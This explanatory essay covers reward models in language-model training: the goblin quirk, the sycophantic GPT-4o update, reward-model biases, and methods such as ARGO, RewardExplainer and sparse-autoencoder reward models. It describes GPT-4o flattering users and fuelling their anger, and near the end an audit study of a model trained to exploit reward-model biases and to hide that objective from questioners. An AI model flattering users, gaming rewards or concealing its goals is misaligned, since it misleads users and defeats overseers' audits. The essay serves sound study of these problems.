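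ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins began as an occasional joke and then spread. Mentions of "goblin" in its answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and they rose further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced the cause. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its answers contained about 78 times as many mentions each as those in the rest of ChatGPT.

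OpenAI then compared answers that the model had written to the same tasks during training, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This percentage doesn't show how much higher the reward was. We would expect about 50% if the words made no difference, but OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were, so we can't judge how easily chance could produce this result.

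These comparisons also used answers as they were written, rather than pairs that differed only in one word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" and leaving the rest alone would have shown whether the word itself raised the score. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from a network trained on human choices or from a model following written instructions, so the case is evidence about rewards in general more than about reward models.

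Developers need to find such preferences early because training can spread them. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. The model's answers were then used as examples in later training, which spread the habit further. OpenAI found mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the training examples for GPT-5.5. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

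### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had a more serious problem with a reward whose purpose it understood well. On 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

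According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one on the main reward and 2 points more on the reward from user feedback. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total, flattery loses 0.4 points overall (−0.8 + 0.4). If it counts for 60%, flattery gains 0.2 (−0.6 + 0.8), so training now pushes the model towards flattery even though neither reward has changed.

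OpenAI's usual checks didn't catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their approval wasn't independent evidence, since the update had been trained partly on the same sort of approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published an experiment that separates the effects of the changes. Unlike in the goblin case, where the builders didn't know that a reward favoured certain words, the builders here knew that user feedback could favour agreeable answers. They failed to predict what that feedback would do in combination with everything else.

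### A concept of a good answer, or a set of correlates

A reward model might have learned what makes an answer good, or only the properties that good answers usually have, such as confidence, neat formatting and a certain length. To find out which, researchers can test it on good answers that lack these properties and bad answers that have them.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this for five reward models, including the one Wang and colleagues studied. It used questions with known answers, mostly about mathematics and general knowledge. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because they often preferred a wrong answer stated without hedging. An older model favoured long solutions to maths problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, had the opposite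 bias and marked down correct solutions for being wordy.

The most revealing test measured whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user. The researchers kept only the questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt and scored the answers again. The models now preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, and the model that Wang and colleagues studied did so 31% of the time. This is much like potemkin understanding, since a model that passes the ordinary test fails on a variation that shouldn't matter.

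Despite these failures, the scores may reflect more than superficial properties. Fein and colleagues also found directions in the activations that represented length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list, and removed them before the model computed its final score. This reduced the biases, but with all three removed, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. If the scores had depended mainly on these properties, accuracy should have fallen much further. Something else in the activations must track which answers people judge to be better, although it could include other correlates that nobody has identified.

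Agreement with the user was harder to remove. Whenever the researchers reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, they also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. They conclude that the models don't represent agreement separately from useful information about quality. That is understandable, because users are often right and a good answer usually fits what they have said.

It is also unclear what a reward model would have to learn to have the right concept. It is trained to predict what raters choose. If raters prefer confident answers with invented details because they can't check them, then a reward model that prefers such answers has learned the raters' standard correctly, and the error is in the data. But a reward model that prefers triple spaces has failed even by the raters' standard, since presumably no rater likes them. More careful raters could correct the preference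 for invented details, but not necessarily the one for triple spaces, since the data may contain no examples with odd spacing for them to judge.

On the evidence so far, these reward models partly grasp what makes an answer good. They rank most ordinary answers sensibly, but an irrelevant change can move the score as much as a real improvement. If a person marked essays this way, we would hesitate to say they knew what a good essay was, even if they agreed with other examiners most of the time.

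### Checkable answers and rubrics

Developers now rely less on such scores in subjects where a computer can check the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a program can compare the solution to a maths problem with a known result, and can check code just as definitely. Developers therefore know why a solution earned its reward. But they may also want to reward other things, such as style or a suitable length, and the correctness check doesn't determine how much weight to give these.

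For open-ended tasks, many developers use rubrics. A rubric lists criteria such as accuracy and tone, and a language model judges how well an answer meets each one. The training program then combines the results into one score. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that DeepSeek replaced single-score reward models with this kind of judge when training DeepSeek-V4 on tasks that are hard to check.

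However, the process often still relies on human choices between pairs of answers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes rule-based checks for logic and code. For tasks without checkable answers, its developers used a model that writes out a comparison between two answers. They trained this model on preference pairs, with a penalty similar to the one for ordinary reward models. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the model that writes the rubrics and the judge that applies them to reproduce people's choices. If raters favour confident answers, such a system can learn to favour them too, and produce a rubric that makes the preference look reasonable.

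*C2* (2026) warns that rubrics can be incomplete or misleading, and trains its judge to reject poor ones. Even a good rubric needs a judge that applies it properly, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that medium-sized models often struggle to do so. It therefore trains the judge to match the median of the marks given by several leading models, which removes the errors of any one model but not the errors they share.

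A rubric improves on a single unexplained number because it shows which criterion earned the points, but it doesn't show why the judge thought the answer met that criterion. A judge could give full marks for accuracy because an answer quotes an official by name, the same mistake Skywork-V2-8B seems to make. Counterfactual rewrites would work just as well on these judges, but Wang and colleagues have so far tested only reward models from the Skywork family.

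## How far a reward model's preferences can be explained

Counterfactual rewrites test one suspected preference at a time, so they can't give a full account of what raises a reward model's scores. Some researchers have therefore trained language models to describe a reward model's choices. Others have built reward models whose scores divide into labelled parts, or have looked for the preferences in the training data.

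### A rubric that reproduces the scores

OpenAI's ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization, tries to turn a reward model into a rubric. Sodhi and colleagues, who published it in March 2026, give a language model a rubric and two answers, and this judge estimates the probability that the first answer is better. The reward model's scores imply a probability too. ARGO looks for the rubric that makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

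KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is the reward model's probability and q is the judge's. The quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they move apart. If the reward model gives answer A a 92% chance of being preferred, the divergence is 0.06 for a rubric that leads the judge to 80% and 0.86 for one that leads it to 30%.

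The search repeats four steps:

1. A second language model, the writer, produces many candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, and the program measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the best ones.
4. The program rewrites the writer's instructions to include feedback on what worked.

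Sodhi and colleagues used ARGO on two reward models, each trained on the choices of a different population. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The table compares one of the best rubrics for each.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Main criteria | Relevance, then usable content such as code or lists | Exactly what the user asked for, then factual accuracy |
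| Place of accuracy in the list | Fourth of eight | Second of six |
| When the facts are uncertain | Marks down refusals to guess if the user invites speculation | Marks down invented details and favours a short refusal |
| Tone | Confident, and accepts the user's premise | Natural, without excessive validation |

The rubric for population A rewards usable content "even if minor inaccuracies". If the reward model scores such content highly, training on it could encourage confident answers that contain mistakes, a risk Sodhi and colleagues compare to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But the two populations also saw different questions and answers, so the contrast between them doesn't isolate what people wanted. Asking both groups to rate the same pairs would remove this confound.

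For population A, a judge using the learned rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs. When ARGO learned from the users' own choices instead, agreement was about 64%, probably because individual choices are noisier than a reward model's scores. Guessing would give 50%, so the 76% result is roughly halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. Some of the improvement over guessing may not come from the rubrics, since a capable judge and a reward model will both prefer a clear answer to a garbled one. Sodhi and colleagues don't report how often the judge agreed without a rubric.

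### Why agreement doesn't reveal the cause

Even near-perfect agreement between a rubric and a reward model wouldn't show that the rubric's criteria determine the model's scores. Suppose the reward model simply adds points for lists. Answers with lists often contain usable plans, titles or steps, so a rubric that rewards usable content would match the model's choices well, even though the model doesn't check whether content is usable. A list of empty remarks would reveal the difference, but ordinary pairs of answers may include few such lists.

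The rubrics for population B also changed a great deal during the search. Early ones strictly capped scores, so an answer with an invented citation could score no more than 3 overall. Later ones used percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The final ones dropped most of the caps and weights, and agreement improved. The reward model stayed the same throughout, so a rubric's structure seems to depend on what the judge can apply reliably. We can't read it as a description of how the reward model combines considerations.

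A rubric can still help us choose what to test. Sodhi and colleagues also ran ARGO on a reward model trained on people's judgements of how web pages look. The resulting rubric ranked visual layout above whether the page worked, and the reward model did score a well-designed page with broken buttons higher than a plainer one. Scoring the same page with its buttons repaired would show whether working buttons affect the score.

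Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a learned rubric, and training a language model on the result, would remove the unwanted behaviour. Their claim that such rubrics can serve as an "auditable spec" of what a reward model rewards is therefore too strong at present.

### Adding a property and taking it away

*RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, explains individual choices and checks the explanations by editing both answers:

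1. The researchers give a language model, the explainer, a question and two answers, and tell it which answer the reward model scored higher. The explainer names properties that might account for the difference.
2. Another model adds each property to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores the edited answers. A property passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
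4. Further training makes the explainer more likely to name properties that pass.

In one case, a user asked for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One answer gave 4 without working and scored 2.4. The other gave 24, with steps that contained an arithmetic error, and scored 4.8. The explainer identified the steps as the reason for the higher score. Adding steps to the first answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the second lowered its score by 3.6. These edits are good evidence that the steps mattered. Correctness can't explain the second answer's higher score, since both answers were wrong.

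The researchers tested their explainers on three open reward models, using 300 new pairs and three properties per pair. They compared the explainers with GPT-4o and with Contrastive Explanations, a 2024 method by Junqi Jiang and colleagues that uses a fixed list of properties. The table gives the range of results in percent.

| Source of the explanation | Adding it raised the score | Removing it lowered the score | Passed both edits | Predicted the preferred answer |
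|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Explanations | 25–30 | 26–28 | 19–23 | 72–74 |
| GPT-4o | 46–50 | 44–47 | 35–38 | 75–79 |
| Trained explainers | 53–65 | 46–59 | 38–48 | 82–92 |

The last two columns measure different things. To test prediction, the researchers showed a judge the named property and the two answers, and asked which answer fitted the property better. The explainer had been told which answer won, so it only had to name something distinctive about that answer. If only the winner has bullet points, "uses bullet points" will pass this test even if bullet points have no effect on the score. The 82–92% results show that the explainers usually describe a real difference between the answers and attribute it to the right one.

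The edits test whether the difference affects the score, and more than half of the named properties failed at least one of these tests. Some of these properties probably just appeared alongside whatever did raise the score. Others may matter only in combination with other properties. For example, headings might help a good answer but not a nonsensical one. Poor editing is a less likely explanation. In a separate check on 50 pairs, two language models rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average, although one of them had also made the edits.

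Passing is also easier than it sounds, because a change of any size in the right direction counts. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of properties would pass both tests. The reported 38–48% is higher, but the fair comparison would be with properties known to be irrelevant, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

They also used the explanations to repair reward models. In cases where the reward model disagreed with people, they looked for properties that had passed both edits, such as padding, polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They added these properties to rejected answers and trained the reward models on the results. On a test of resistance to superficial tricks, the repaired models beat models given the same amount of ordinary extra training by 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 percentage points. The gains are small, but they suggest that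 some of the explanations described real weaknesses.

### A score as a sum of features

Instead of explaining a finished reward model from outside, builders can design one whose score is easier to take apart. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a Llama 3 model in half and attached a sparse autoencoder's encoder to its middle layer. The encoder turns the activations at the end of an answer into features, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

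r = Σ z_i w_i

Here z_i is how active feature *i* is, and w_i is a weight that the model learns from human choices. In the version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at most 192 of about 65,500 features are active for any answer, so the score has at most 192 terms. An ordinary reward model's formula is just as simple, but its terms have no labels. In this model, GPT-4o labels each feature after reading examples that activate it. For instance, a feature labelled as harmful advice has a negative weight, and one labelled as calculation and programming has a positive weight.

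This design doesn't seem to lower scores. Zhang and colleagues report that their best model, which has 4.3 billion weights, scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for a leading ordinary reward model with 7.5 billion. When they replaced the trained encoder with one that started from random weights, the score fell to 68.4%.

The feature labels are less convincing. The examples for a feature labelled "ethical considerations" include a sentence inviting the user to ask further questions, and the examples for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about a German who has come to a bar for the sausages. If the first feature responds partly to polite closings, a developer who trusted its label would mistake a reward for politeness as a reward for ethical content.

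Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could control the scores by multiplying the weight of the feature most closely linked to safety. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, and the overall distribution of other scores hardly changed. But the formula guarantees that increasing a weight changes the score exactly where that feature is active. The experiment is therefore useful for showing where the feature is active, but it adds little evidence about what the feature represents.

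The sum also explains only the last step of the computation. The layers below the encoder determine which features activate, and Zhang and colleagues retrained those layers on human choices while keeping the encoder fixed. A feature that responded to one concept before the retraining may now respond to something else. The method also applies to a new reward model rather than one that a company already uses. *SAFER* (2025) instead applies a sparse autoencoder to the activations of an existing reward model. It looks for safety features and tests their usefulness by corrupting or cleaning the preference data.

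### Preferences in the training data

Builders can also study the choices that a reward model learns from. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven public datasets. They converted both answers in each pair into vectors, subtracted one from the other and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. It had 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active for a typical pair. A language model described each feature, and the researchers estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with answer length held constant.

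The preferences a dataset can measure are distinct from the preferences people express in it. If both answers in every pair are formal, people's choices can't show whether they prefer formality. The same applies to triple spaces if no pair differs in spacing.

The datasets record conflicting preferences. In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often when the other answer was toxic. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Reddit users favoured jokes that HH-RLHF's raters disliked. Developers often combine such datasets, so a reward model may learn from contradictory choices without anyone having decided which should take priority.

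A preference in the data can also be narrower than it looks. In one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on these choices might still give lower scores to answers about sustainability when the user asked about it.

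The features describe much, but not all, of what a reward model can learn from these datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. On average across the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers left out most questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems, so we can't learn much from these results about how people weigh correctness.

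Movva and colleagues accept that the features are only correlated with people's choices, but they did test whether the choices affect a reward model. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature for refusals was strongest, and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing scores 25%, and the rest of its performance hardly changed. This is strong evidence that training on the original pairs had made the reward model prefer unsafe answers.

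### Several experts in one reward model

A mixture-of-experts reward model has several scoring parts, called experts, and a router that decides how much each one counts for a given question:

r(question, answer) = Σ π_k(question) × r_k(question, answer)

Here π_k is the router's weight for expert *k*, and r_k is that expert's score. Ideally, each expert will take on a recognisable job. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that ordinary training doesn't produce this. The router gave every expert nearly the same weight, and the experts behaved much alike. The researchers then added penalties for spreading a question over many experts, for neglecting some experts, and for correlated preferences among experts.

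With the penalties, the experts divided Reddit questions into academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics, although the researchers hadn't given the model these labels. Of the questions the router weighted most heavily toward each expert, 84.8% belonged to that expert's main topic, compared with 60.8% without the penalties. For example, the router gave the cooking expert a weight of 0.877 for a question about crushing garlic. The penalties also lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%.

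Knowing the topic doesn't explain the choice, however. The router sees only the question, so its weights are the same for both answers, and they can't show why one answer about garlic beat the other. The same group takes up this problem in *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026). For each expert, it calculates:

contribution to the gap = π_k × (r_k(answer A) − r_k(answer B))

If the cooking expert has a weight of 0.88 and scores answer A 2 points higher than answer B, it contributes 1.76 points to the gap between the answers. The contributions of all the experts add up to the whole gap. To describe an expert, the researchers take the ten pairs of answers to which it contributes most and have a language model summarise what those pairs have in common.

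They also compared this method with the others on the same Reddit data. The table's second column gives the correlation between the behavior a description implies and the actual behavior of the feature or expert on new examples. The third column shows how often removing the feature or expert changes the choice on the pairs where it is most prominent.

| Method | Accuracy of the reward model (%) | Fit of the descriptions | Choice changes on removal (%) |
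|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' features | 62.7 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| Movva and colleagues' features | 65.5 | 0.23 | 8.9 |
| Experts, described by topic | 70.4 | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| Experts, described by contribution | 68.6 | 0.42 | 7.2 |

The researchers ran all the methods themselves. They averaged five runs for both kinds of expert but ran the two feature-based methods only once each, so the ranking of the methods needs outside confirmation. Even the best descriptions fit only moderately well, and removing an expert rarely changes which answer wins, even on the pairs most typical of that expert. Describing one expert therefore seldom explains why an answer won, since the remaining experts would usually have produced the same result. The expert may still have had some influence, because removing it could shrink a large gap between the two answers' scores without reversing it.

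### An audit with a known answer

In most of these studies, nobody knows the reward model's true preferences, so it is impossible to check whether an explanation has missed something important. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created a case with a known answer in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on fake articles and memos that reported them as fact. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases.

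The model also exploited the other five biases, as well as new ones described in a prompt. It had therefore learned a general tendency to do whatever it had been told reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it to hide this tendency when questioned.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three had access to the model itself and its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. This is only limited evidence for the value of looking inside the model, because all three successful teams relied on finding the small set of training documents that described the biases. Some used sparse autoencoder features that were highly active on those documents, and others got information from the model by questioning it aggressively. Marks and colleagues found that the fastest team could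 have used a simpler search of the data instead of the autoencoder.

The game can't separate the value of the data from the value of the model's internals, because no team had only one of them. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because the training data contained explicit descriptions of the biases. Preference data contain no such descriptions. To learn that raters favour confident answers, an auditor would have to infer it from thousands of choices, none of which shows the preference by itself.

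The teams also investigated a language model trained to score highly with reward models, rather than a reward model itself. A closer test would plant several biases in the pairs used to train a reward model, including one as odd as the preference for triple spaces, and ask outside teams to find them.

### What builders can say about one score

Suppose a builder wants to know why one answer scored 6.7 points more than another. *RewardExplainer* contains such a case. A user asks whether a MacBook has three or four legs. One answer explains that it is a laptop and has none, and scores 3.6. The other says that it typically has four, and scores −3.1. The explainer named three properties of the first answer, and all of them passed both edits:

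| Property | Change when added to the wrong answer | Change when removed from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what the object is before answering | +1.46 | −2.29 |
| Clarifies the context to avoid misunderstanding | +5.56 | −0.33 |
| Describes the object's physical structure | +5.73 | −0.69 |

The builder now knows how much each of these edits moved the score. But the additions total 12.8 points, nearly twice the gap, and the removals total only 3.3, about half of it, so the three properties can't be separate shares of the gap. They probably overlap, because a sentence about a laptop's flat base may also correct the claim that it has legs, and the effects of both edits would then count the same correction. The explainer also never named the most obvious property, that the first answer is right.

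The parts of a reward model built from features or experts add up exactly to its score, so the builder can list every term and see which were largest. But the labels on those terms are imprecise, and the list doesn't explain why a feature was active or why an expert preferred one answer. Other explanations use clear words but don't add up to the score, and no method yet provides both clear terms and an exact sum.

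An explanation of one of a reward model's scores may not hold for another. Triple spaces, for example, raised the scores of political answers but lowered those of workplace emails.
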